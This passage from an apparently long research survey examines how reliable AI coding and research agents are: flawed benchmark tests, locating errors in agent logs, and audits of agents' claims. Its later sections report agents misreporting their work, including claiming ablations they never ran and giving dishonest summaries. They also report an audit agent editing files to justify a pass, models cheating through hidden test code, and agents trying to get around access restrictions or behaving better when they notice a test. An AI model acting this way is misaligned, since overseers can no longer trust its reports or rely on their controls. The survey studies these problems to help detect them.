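All of these results rely on the project's tests to determine whether a patch is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that those tests are reliable. The company examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, or about 82.

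In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem from Pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out. In one case, the developers of SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the benchmark tests all three fixes even though its description covers only one.

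An agent that solves such a problem as described could fail on all five attempts, and Mehta's measure would record a silent semantic failure. The eight tasks that no model solved are the obvious suspects. GPT-5 submitted patches for all eight, so they must be among its 19 silent failures. Leaving them out gives:

SSFR = (11 × 5) / (139 − 40) = 55 / 99 ≈ 56%

At least one other model passed the tests on each of the remaining 11 tasks, so those tests can be passed. They could still be unfair, because a model may pass by using the expected name by chance or by reproducing the original fix from memory. OpenAI found that all three models it probed could reproduce exact details of some problems or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, could reproduce the code that the developers deleted in the Astropy task. The true figure for GPT-5 may therefore be lower than 56%, but flawed tests are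 unlikely to explain all of its repeated failures.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found few good patches among those that the tests had rejected. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed patches for three of the benchmark's projects. These included 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems.

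This need not contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two investigations addressed different questions. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and only for problems that o3 often failed. METR checked whether patches written by agents were good enough to accept. An agent can easily write a wrong patch for a problem that also has a bad test, and a maintainer may turn down a working patch because of its style. The sample is also small. If the tests wrongly rejected patches on one problem in ten, finding only one such case among 27 would not be surprising.

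Conversely, code can pass its tests and still not be fit to use as it stands. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none of the 15 ready to merge. One of the four had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four.

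METR's 2026 follow-up is larger and uses newer models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests and the 31 that had failed, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

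Some of these rejections concerned only style or a project's conventions, which matter less in a one-off experiment. In other cases the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else, and the tests did not catch the failure. METR notes that the agents had one try and no feedback, so better instructions might remove many of the faults.

Replacing SWE-bench Verified has not solved the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The most common fault human reviewers found, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, was tests that check too little and so can pass an incomplete fix. Professional developers wrote the tests for SWE-bench Verified, and three experts screened each problem. A test that an agent writes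 for its own experiment, without such screening, deserves considerably less trust.

### The same error in a clinical analysis

In data analysis, unlike software repair, an agent has to decide which cases to include and how to model them. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied repeated errors in this kind of work in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They used a published study of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The data and the original analysis script are public, so the researchers could compare the agent's results with a reference.

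Wu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three products. Chat is a conversation, Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom to choose its own methods. In each product, one prompt asked for research questions, a second asked the agent to plan and carry out an analysis of three outcomes, and a third supplied a detailed plan to follow. They ran each combination of product and prompt in three independent sessions, for a total of 27. Eighteen sessions involved an analysis, and 17 of those produced results.

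The first outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The reference analysis includes 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code sessions included 5,794, which is 184 too few. Their code used a strict inequality (such as "greater than") where the reference also includes the boundary value. One of the three Cowork sessions also included 5,794. Seven of the nine sessions agreed on the wrong number, so a majority vote would have chosen it.

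When Wu and colleagues questioned the model without giving it any files, it recalled the correct published figure of 5,978. In the analysis sessions, however, it reported whatever its code had printed.

The missing eyes had little effect on the main results. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed session. The hazard ratio for starting vision, which measures how much faster eyes reach the target if they start with better vision, was 1.434 for every five letters in the reference analysis. Five of the six Chat and Code sessions gave 1.075 for a single letter, which is equivalent to about 1.44 for five letters (1.075⁵). A researcher who compared only these estimates would have concluded that everything was correct, but comparing the number of eyes would have revealed the error immediately.

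With the detailed plan, seven of the eight completed sessions included the right number of eyes, but all eight had a different error. The agent included the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the plan contained an instruction to leave it out and the reason for doing so. The same error occurred with a plan that the agent wrote itself. That plan, one of the best in the study, excluded the injection count, but the agent's code included it.

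This second error produced different answers across sessions. Four of the sessions gave hazard ratios between 1.22 and 1.26, and the other four gave ratios close to the reference. Repetition would have helped here, because a researcher who saw the disagreement would have had reason to look for a fault. The researcher still would not have known which sessions to trust, and the ones close to the reference also had the unwanted variable in their models.

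One of the Cowork sessions produced a result that looked better than the original. Its code split the patients' records into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks which eyes reach the outcome first, from 0.749 to 0.867. The same session reversed another finding, reporting that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this paradoxical and confidently interpreted it, but did not question the code.

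Wu and colleagues studied one model on one dataset that people had already cleaned, with only three sessions per combination. Their results show that an agent can repeat an analytical error across independent sessions, but not how often this happens in other work.

The reference analysis was also flawed. Its statistical model assumed that each variable's effect stays constant over time, but several variables violated this assumption, and the original script did not account for related measurements from the same patient. In the 27 original sessions, the agent never tested the assumption, and its models also left out the adjustment for related measurements. Matching the published result could therefore mean repeating its mistakes. When Wu and colleagues later told the agent explicitly to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 sessions. Mehta's general prompts to think or test first had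 made almost no difference, so naming the exact check to run may be more useful.

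## Experiments on finding the fault and reading the whole codebase

A diagnostic check can show that a result is wrong without showing which part of the project caused the error. When an agent has edited a project in several places, a researcher can look for the faulty edit by undoing some of the edits, rerunning the experiment and seeing whether the right result returns. This works well only under conditions that research code often doesn't meet.

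### Halving the list of suspects

Programmers use a method called bisection to find a faulty edit, halving the list of candidates with each comparison. Suppose an agent has made eight edits to a working experiment, and one of them has lowered its score. The researcher applies four of the edits to the original code. If the score drops below the original, the faulty edit is among those four. Otherwise, it is among the other four. The researcher then tests two of the four remaining edits, and finally one of the last two. Three comparisons are enough for eight edits because 2³ = 8, and ten are enough for about a thousand.

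Bisection assumes that only one edit is faulty, that the code still runs with any combination of the edits, and that every comparison gives the right answer. Reliable comparisons are expensive in machine learning because scores vary with the seed. A standard formula gives the number of seeds needed for each version of the code:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across seeds, and δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power). To detect a difference of one standard deviation, the researcher needs 2 × 7.84, or about 16 seeds for each version. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many, about 63.

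The search through eight edits would then need 16 runs of the original code and 16 of each of the three test versions, 64 in total. If each run took six hours, like the longest expert solution in RExBench, one machine would need 16 days. Even then, if the faulty edit were in the tested group every time, the researcher would have only about a 51% chance (0.8³) of detecting the real drop in all three tests.

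### Two faults that offset each other

Bisection also works less well when there are two faults. Suppose the classifier from the opening example has a true accuracy of 70%. The overlap between its training and test data adds 12 points to the score. The agent has also set the wrong learning rate (which controls how far the model's weights move at each training step), and this error removes 9 points. If the two effects add, the script reports 70 + 12 − 9 = 73%.

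| | Overlap left in | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong learning rate | 73% | 61% |
| Right learning rate | 82% | 70% |

Removing the overlap is correct, but it lowers the score from 73% to 61%. This looks like a regression, so an agent that is trying to improve the score has every reason to undo the fix. If it then corrects the learning rate, the score rises to 82%. Removing the overlap now would lower the score to its true value of 70%, so the agent would undo that fix again. An agent that keeps only changes that raise the score therefore increases its error from three points to 12.

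The misleading drop is also much easier to detect than the original error. If scores have a standard deviation of three points across seeds, detecting a three-point error takes 16 seeds per version, and the researcher would need a correct version to compare with. A 12-point drop is four standard deviations, so by the formula one run per version is enough to detect it.

A researcher who uses bisection might find only one of the two faults, even with a correct original to compare against. If the faults are in different halves of the list, the search continues in one half and never tests the other. Fixing only the overlap would leave the score at 61%, nine points below the original, so the researcher would know that something was still wrong. In a new experiment, the researcher would have no original score to compare against.

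The effects of real faults may not simply add. If the wrong learning rate lowers the model's accuracy on the 600 unseen test items to 61% but it still gets all 400 repeated items right, the script reports (400 + 366) / 1,000 = 76.6%, not 73%. Removing the overlap would then lower the score by 15.6 points, making the correct fix look even worse. The researcher has to keep the fix anyway, because test items don't belong in the training data.

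### Finding and reading the relevant code

An agent also has to know which parts of the project to suspect. Agents did better when RExBench gave them hints about where to look, which suggests that they sometimes struggle with this.

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reading code separately from editing it. The agents had to answer 720 questions about 15 open-source Python projects, some with more than 800,000 lines of code. The answers often depended on facts scattered across several files.

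The study compared two ways of searching, using the same four models for each. With index search, the agent queries a prepared index that returns passages similar in meaning to its query, and it can also open files. With subagent search, a planning agent sends a subagent to explore the project with text searches, and the subagent returns only a condensed result. Claude Code and Codex use an arrangement similar to subagent search.

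Another model graded the answers, and its verdicts matched the majority view of three software engineers on 84% of a sample of 800. Agents answered 65.2% of the questions correctly with index search and 46.2% with subagent search. Much of this gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which did 49.6 percentage points worse with subagent search. The other three models did 5.6 to 10.6 points worse.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues then classified all 1,621 failed answers by cause. A model assigned the categories, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 400.

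| Cause of the failure | Index search (631 failures) | Subagent search (990 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched but never found the right file or code | 53.6% | 24.4% |
| Answered after little or no reading | 18.1% | 6.0% |
| Read the right file but misread it | 17.1% | 5.4% |
| Tool errors kept the agent from the material | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Went round in a loop or stalled | 2.9% | 13.5% |
| Hand-off between planner and subagent broke down | 0% | 41.8% |

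In 80% of the failures with index search, the agent lacked the information it needed because it did not find the code, read very little or ran into tool errors. In another 17%, it had the right file in its context but misread it.

A better search tool or a map of the project may help an agent that never finds the right file, but would do little for one that finds the file and misreads it. The agents that misread the right file had opened roughly four times as many files as those that never found the code.

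Agents sometimes reported that existing code did not exist. This happened in 94 answers with index search (14.9% of its failures) and 84 with subagent search (8.5% of its failures). Subagent search produced more failures overall, so the rate was about 3% of all answers with either method. In a research project, an agent that wrongly reports a function as missing may write a second version that behaves differently.

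Delegating work to subagents added a kind of failure that a single agent cannot have. The subagents made 68.8% of the tool calls, and the planner received only what they passed on. When this hand-off failed, the planner still returned a fluent, confident answer 91% of the time, which would have given a user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

With subagent search, failures to find the code fell from 11.7% to 8.4% of all answers, and misreadings fell from 3.8% to 1.8%. But hand-off breakdowns affected another 14.4% of answers, which more than cancelled the gain. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because each failure has only one recorded cause, and a subagent's misreading could have been recorded as a hand-off breakdown.

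The study does not isolate the effect of delegation, because the two methods also use different search tools. It also stopped any attempt that reached 15 minutes or 80 steps, which may have hurt the longer searches by subagents. Each question started a fresh session and required no editing. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues point out that keeping raw search results out of the planner's context could help more in a long session with many tasks, which is closer to how researchers use agents.

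### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers have also tried to find faults in an agent's log, where an early mistake may be easier to recognise than its effects on the final code. This is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are general questions that often require web searches, so the evidence applies only indirectly to research code.

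For each log, three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labeling took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

The definition assumes that once someone corrects the mistake, the later steps will be correct too. With two independent faults, as in the classifier example, the label would therefore identify only the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separately records the origin of a failure, the earliest step at which the work went off course in a way that led to the failure. This origin can come before the decisive error.

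Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the decisive error in three ways:

- It read the whole log at once and named the agent and the step.
- It read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw.
- It decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this with the chosen half until one step remained.

Reading the whole log gave the highest accuracy in identifying the agent at fault, 53.5%. For identifying the exact step, the highest accuracy was 14.2%, from reading the log step by step, compared with 11.6% for choosing a step at random, averaged the same way.

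Halving the log resembles bisection, but at each stage the model relies on its own judgement instead of running a new experiment. About a third of the logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and these average 52 steps. Finding one step among 52 takes about six choices, so a model that chose correctly 80% of the time would reach the correct step in about 26% of cases (0.8⁶). GPT-4o reached it in 6.9%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods were almost never right.

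Results have improved since then. *ReCast* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, which found the exact step in 19% of the hand-designed system's logs when it read them step by step. It found the step in 32% of the dataset's other logs, which have at most ten steps each and come from agents assembled by an algorithm. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, reached 29.1% and 46.0% on the same two groups.

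*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 52.7% of the decisive errors across the whole dataset with the model GLM-5.2. The method first records which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks steps that look suspicious, traces where their information came from and what happened to it later, and asks the model to choose the decisive error from this smaller set. The same model found 17.9% when it read the whole log at once, so most of the improvement came from the method.

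An example from Deng and colleagues shows how an agent can misread information it already has. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings, and another compared two top-ten lists to count the films they shared. The table placed *Demon Slayer* tenth in one of the lists, but the second agent replaced it with the film ranked just below, so it counted five shared films instead of six. Searching again would not have helped, because the right ranking was already in the log.

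A researcher may not need to know the exact step where the fault occurred. Deng and colleagues came within three steps of it in 71.7% of cases, which would leave about seven steps to read. However, most logs in Who&When have ten steps or fewer, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

### Injected errors and real ones

Labelling real failures by hand is slow, so some newer datasets create failures by adding an error to an agent's run. Who&When Pro does this at a single, known step. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small model to rank the steps in each log by their wording. The model found the exact faulty step in 90.86% of the Who&When Pro logs, but in only 27.06% of the logs in TraceElephant, a dataset of natural failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

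The natural failures are harder partly because their logs are longer, averaging about 27 steps compared with six, and partly because Duan and colleagues had far fewer of them to train on. But some of the high scores on Who&When Pro have a less reassuring explanation.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) trained a simple classifier that reads each step separately from the rest of the log. It found the faulty step in all 311 logs from ALFAgent, one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, and in 95.2% of the logs from another, smolagents. In these logs, the wording of the injected step was enough to identify it.

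In the ALFAgent logs, the agent's written reasoning also stops right after the injected error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what it says, finds the error in 310 of the 311 logs. Xu and Gao trained two language models on these logs, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1, which had no training on these labels, found 58.8% of the errors in the original logs, but its score fell by only four points.

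*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution "nearly saturated" on Who&When Pro's single-agent logs. Both ALFAgent and smolagents are single-agent systems, so these scores may reflect clues in the wording more than an ability to diagnose failures.

A method that does better than another on injected errors can do worse on natural ones. Xu and Gao tested this on another dataset, AFTraj. A classifier that read only the words of the current step identified 65.7% of injected errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 identified 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. All the coding failures in that test set are injected, so it offers little evidence about the mistakes agents make in code on their own.

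*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that scores on real failures are low largely because the benchmarks accept only one answer. Several steps may reasonably be blamed for a failure, but a model loses credit if it names one that the annotators did not choose. This criticism is fair, particularly since the experts who labelled Who&When were often unsure themselves. But accepting several answers would not solve the practical problem, because a researcher whose code has two faults needs to find both, and a tool that names one defensible step can still miss the other.

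### How errors build up

*Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2026) counted the Python errors in the logs of 3,977 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by eight agents available in January 2025. The agents resolved 54.4% of the problems when they hit no errors and 58.6% when they hit one or two, but 37.2% when they hit 11 to 15 and 22.6% when they hit more than 20.

Attempts with more errors also tended to take more steps (correlation 0.59). Chen and colleagues caution that this does not establish causation. A hard problem can produce both more errors and a lower success rate, even if the errors do no damage.

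Some kinds of error were also more likely to recur than others. Missing software modules caused the most errors, but only 14% of these recurred within the same attempt. Violations of a database's consistency rules recurred at least half the time, and when they did, they occurred ten or more times on average. An agent that keeps hitting the same error probably hasn't found its cause, and each repetition takes up more of its context window.

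As in RExBench, an absence of visible errors was no guarantee of success, since those attempts still failed about 46% of the time.

### Whether more context helps

The log experiments suggest that giving a model more text solves only part of the problem, although people often blame these failures on agents lacking global context, a view of the project as a whole. When GPT-4o read an entire Who&When log at once, it named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, compared with 32% when it read step by step. But it named the exact step only 8.7% of the time, which was worse than guessing, compared with 14.2% when it read step by step.

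*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gives two reasons why long logs are hard to read. Related steps may be far apart, with other agents' work in between, and the important details may be surrounded by long passages of reasoning and tool output. The method works backwards from the final result, following hand-offs between agents and values that reappear in later steps. The model receives the steps found this way in detail and a brief overview of the rest.

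The method was tested on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 logs that average 156 steps. In each test, it found the exact step slightly more often than the most accurate rival, by 1.8 to 3.3 points, while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens. A well-chosen part of the log, with an outline of the rest, seems to be at least as useful as the full log.

A researcher can often use the log to tell whether an agent lacked information or misread it. If the agent never opened the file that sets the learning rate, it lacked the information, and pointing it to the file may be enough. If it opened the file and reported the wrong value, the researcher should ask it to compare that value with the line it came from. With subagents, the researcher needs both the planner's log and the subagent's, since a subagent may have read the file correctly but left the value out of its summary. Neither log will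 help with a setting that someone chose weeks earlier and never wrote down.

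## Audits that compare what agents claim with what they did

A log can also show whether an agent's report of its own work is true. An auditor compares the report with the code, logs and output files, and counts the claims they do not support. The auditor does not need an expert solution for comparison, so researchers can audit an experiment even when nobody knows the right answer.

### Checking a report claim by claim

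Suppose the agent in the classifier example had written a fuller report, with three claims that the project's files can confirm or contradict.

| Claim | Where to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The script ran with five seeds | Log | Contradicted: the log contains one seed |
| The script measured an accuracy of 82% | Log | Supported: the script printed 82% |
| The training data contains no test items | Data files | Contradicted: 400 items are in both |

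An auditor who reads only the log finds one unsupported claim, but finds two after also comparing the data files. A low count may therefore mean only that the auditor checked too little. An unsupported claim can still be true, because the agent may have run the experiment and then deleted the script.

A script, a person or a model can check an agent's claims against what it did. A script can count the random seeds in a log the same way every time, but it checks only what its author thought of. A person can judge whether the evidence fits the claim but rarely has time to rerun everything. A model can read and run the code of many projects, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent it audits.

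### Experiments that the code did not contain

The most detailed audits of this kind come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its output. Researchers in this field often claim to have found a circuit, a group of parts that together perform a task. They can test the claim by ablation, which means disabling those parts and checking whether the model can still do the task.

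*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) audited three projects with an agent built for the purpose. It describes research agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when the code showed they had not, and that claimed to have validated a cause using checks that could not establish one. In a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan gives an example of a "validation" that never ran the model and only checked whether a part of the network was on a list of parts already in the circuit.

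These are case studies without counts. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested a more developed version of MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. In ten, a research agent tried to replicate a published finding; in ten, it worked on an open-ended question; and people wrote the other ten. MechEvalAgent answers yes-or-no questions about each project, such as whether the code follows the plan, whether it runs, and whether the evidence justifies the conclusions. It also reruns the experiments without seeing the original report, and a separate agent compares the results.

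The code did not match the stated plan in seven of the 30 projects (23.3%), and the conclusions were not sufficiently justified in the same number. In one replication, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% on the measure of how much of the model's performance the circuit retained. In another project, disabling the agent's supposedly important circuit had 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts.

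These rates include the human-written projects, so they are not failure rates for agents alone. One human-written project, for a paper on removing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two of the paper's analyses. The researchers may well have run those analyses without publishing the scripts, but a reader cannot tell from the files.

Some headline figures also sound worse than the failure rates of the individual checks. Bai and colleagues found at least one coherence failure, such as a mismatch between the evidence and a claim, in 80% of projects. The consistency checks, which account for most of these failures, had an average failure rate of only 27.3%. A project that faced five independent checks with that failure rate would have about an 80% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.727⁵). The most common consistency failure was a missing test of statistical significance, which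 is a weakness but much less serious than an invented ablation.

### What people and models miss

Three of the researchers audited the same projects with the same checklist, one person per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the researchers had missed. The researchers found 63% of the combined 138 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 86%.

These figures permit a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. If the two had searched independently, the estimated total would be

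N = (87 × 118) / 67 ≈ 153

where 118 is the number the agent found. Both would then have missed about 15. The true number could be higher, because people and models both tend to find the obvious failures. It could also be lower, because some of the agent's extra findings are matters of interpretation. For instance, it marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where the people did not.

The comparison also favours the agent somewhat, because it audited each project three times and the person only once. Bai and colleagues recorded a failure if any of the agent's three audits found one. But people needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by other agents and about an hour for human-written ones.

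In a project on how a model predicts acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's output and the full model's. It did not disclose that its code had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset and got 0.72 in all three audits. The person who read the project recorded no problem.

In another project, the human judge criticised an agent for switching language models without justification. The code showed that it switched only because the first model had failed to load. But people also caught errors that the audit agent missed. For example, one research agent reported that a particular neuron gave an average gain of 0.13 across several tasks, when the figure came from translation alone.

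The audit agent made some of the same mistakes it was looking for. In early trials, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although it had been told not to. When told to copy and rerun the exact code, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or changed the copy without reporting it. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. Researchers who use any agent as an auditor should do the same.

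The ability to run code made a large difference. The full system agreed with the human judges on more than 80% of the checks. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed on about 45% on average and marked too many projects as failing. Two judges who each failed 27% of checks at random would agree about 60% of the time, so 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, but it is still clearly better than chance.

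### Misleading reports in which every claim is true

A report can match its code and still mislead. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) identifies four failures in AI-scientist systems, which automate research from the idea to the finished paper. These systems can choose inappropriate benchmarks, leak test data into training, misuse metrics, and select results after seeing them. An auditor who checked only the paper's text could miss all four.

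Selective reporting is perhaps the hardest kind of misreporting to detect. Suppose an agent trains a model with five seeds and reports only the best score. If scores have a standard deviation of three points, the best of five will be about 3.5 points above the true mean on average. The reported score is in the log, and the report is accurate if it claims only that one run achieved it. The auditor needs the logs of all five runs to see that the agent reported only the best one.

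*MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, requires agents to keep such records. Its instructions forbid synthetic results and fake data, and require a log, figures and a summary that includes the experiment's limitations. A later step combines the earlier outputs into a full paper, so an error in the summary can carry over into the paper, and an auditor who reads only the paper would have nothing to compare it with.

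The same instructions allow an agent to test on a smaller subset if the dataset is too large. That is sensible, but the agent must then report that it used a subset. The acronym project would have been much less troubling if the agent had written that its correlation came from 20 examples.

### How often new models misreport their work

Developers also measure false reports before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of "coding deception", which counts a model's final response as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did, for example by falsely claiming that it completed an action, verified a result or had access to a tool. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol gave deceptive responses four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

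The fourfold reduction is substantial, but researchers cannot use the observed rates to predict how often they will encounter a false claim. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in the company's products. As OpenAI acknowledges, the rates should therefore differ from those in ordinary use.

In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol's final message failed to mention that the tool was unavailable 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Astra. That is a factor of almost 50, whereas OpenAI originally reported a factor of ten. The company slightly updated its tests between the two reports, so the exact ratio is probably less reliable than the finding that Astra failed less often.

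OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in everyday coding. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, kept the earlier turns unchanged, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools, and a monitoring model looked for misaligned behaviour. The monitor raised a low-severity flag on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

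Overclaiming success usually falls in this low-severity group, but the group also includes other misbehaviour, so 13.62% is not the rate of false completion claims. A monitor that relies partly on a model's written reasoning can also miss a fault that the model did not detect. In the classifier example, the reasoning would give no sign of a problem with the 82% if the agent had not detected one.

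Anthropic tests a model's reporting separately from its coding by asking it to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Because the failures are visible in the session, the test measures whether a model will admit to a known problem. It provides little evidence about whether the model would find a silent semantic error.

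Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of attempts, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in about half of Astra's attempts at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed in Astra were not substantial evidence either way. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that some of Anthropic's reassuring verdicts in the card are more confident than its methods justify.

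### When cheating counts as success

False success also distorts measurements of what models can do. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

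The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if METR discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the first method puts these tasks beyond the model's horizon and the other two put them within it.

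METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this can underestimate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

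METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate measured on one test may not carry over to a researcher's own project. Anyone comparing published success rates still needs to know how the evaluators scored attempts that reached the right number by a forbidden method.

### Why agents claim success

One explanation is that training rewards reports that look good. If a grader sees a confident summary but cannot easily check the work behind it, the model may learn to write confident summaries. This fits what Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He finds that agents oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks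 that a program cannot easily check.

His observations come from his own experience, and ordinary error could also explain the pattern, since a task that is hard for a grader to check is usually hard for the agent to check too. The improvement in newer models is some evidence that training matters, because OpenAI changed the training data and grading for Astra and penalised cheating. But penalties can reduce a behaviour whatever caused it, and other changes to the model may have contributed.

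OpenAI blames much of its agents' misbehaviour in coding on overeagerness to finish the task, combined with reading the user's instructions too permissively. Mehta's experiment with bugs that developers had already fixed supports the idea that agents are biased toward acting, because they still submitted a patch in most attempts. In another of OpenAI's tests, where a warning or access restriction blocked the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts, compared with 19% for Astra. Overeagerness can explain why an agent invents data when a download fails, but it is a less convincing explanation when an agent stops after one seed out of five, since an agent eager to act could have run the other four.

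Agents may also repeat false statements from their own earlier summaries. After compaction or delegation, an agent may have only a summary of the original log. If an early summary turns "debug run finished" into "run finished", every later report can repeat the mistake without any intent to deceive. The evidence for this is indirect. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues saw confident answers after failed hand-offs, but these answered questions about code and were not reports on experiments. A direct test would compare agents' reports on the same run, written with and without the original log.

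There is stronger evidence that agents exploit weak checks, at least on very hard tasks. METR gives examples, and *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on coding problems that had no legitimate solution. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45.0% of cases, and in 37.5% when its instructions discouraged cheating. With such instructions, in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated in 31.6% of cases and Mythos Preview in 3.8%.

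Asking agents not to cheat therefore helps much more with some models than with others. Impossible tasks are also an extreme case, because an honest agent can only report failure. But researchers do sometimes set such tasks, for example when they ask an agent to beat a baseline with a method that cannot beat it.

These explanations can all be true at once. An agent might be overeager on one task and misled by its own summary on another, and an audit that finds only the unsupported claim cannot show which explanation applies.

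### Misalignment or ordinary error

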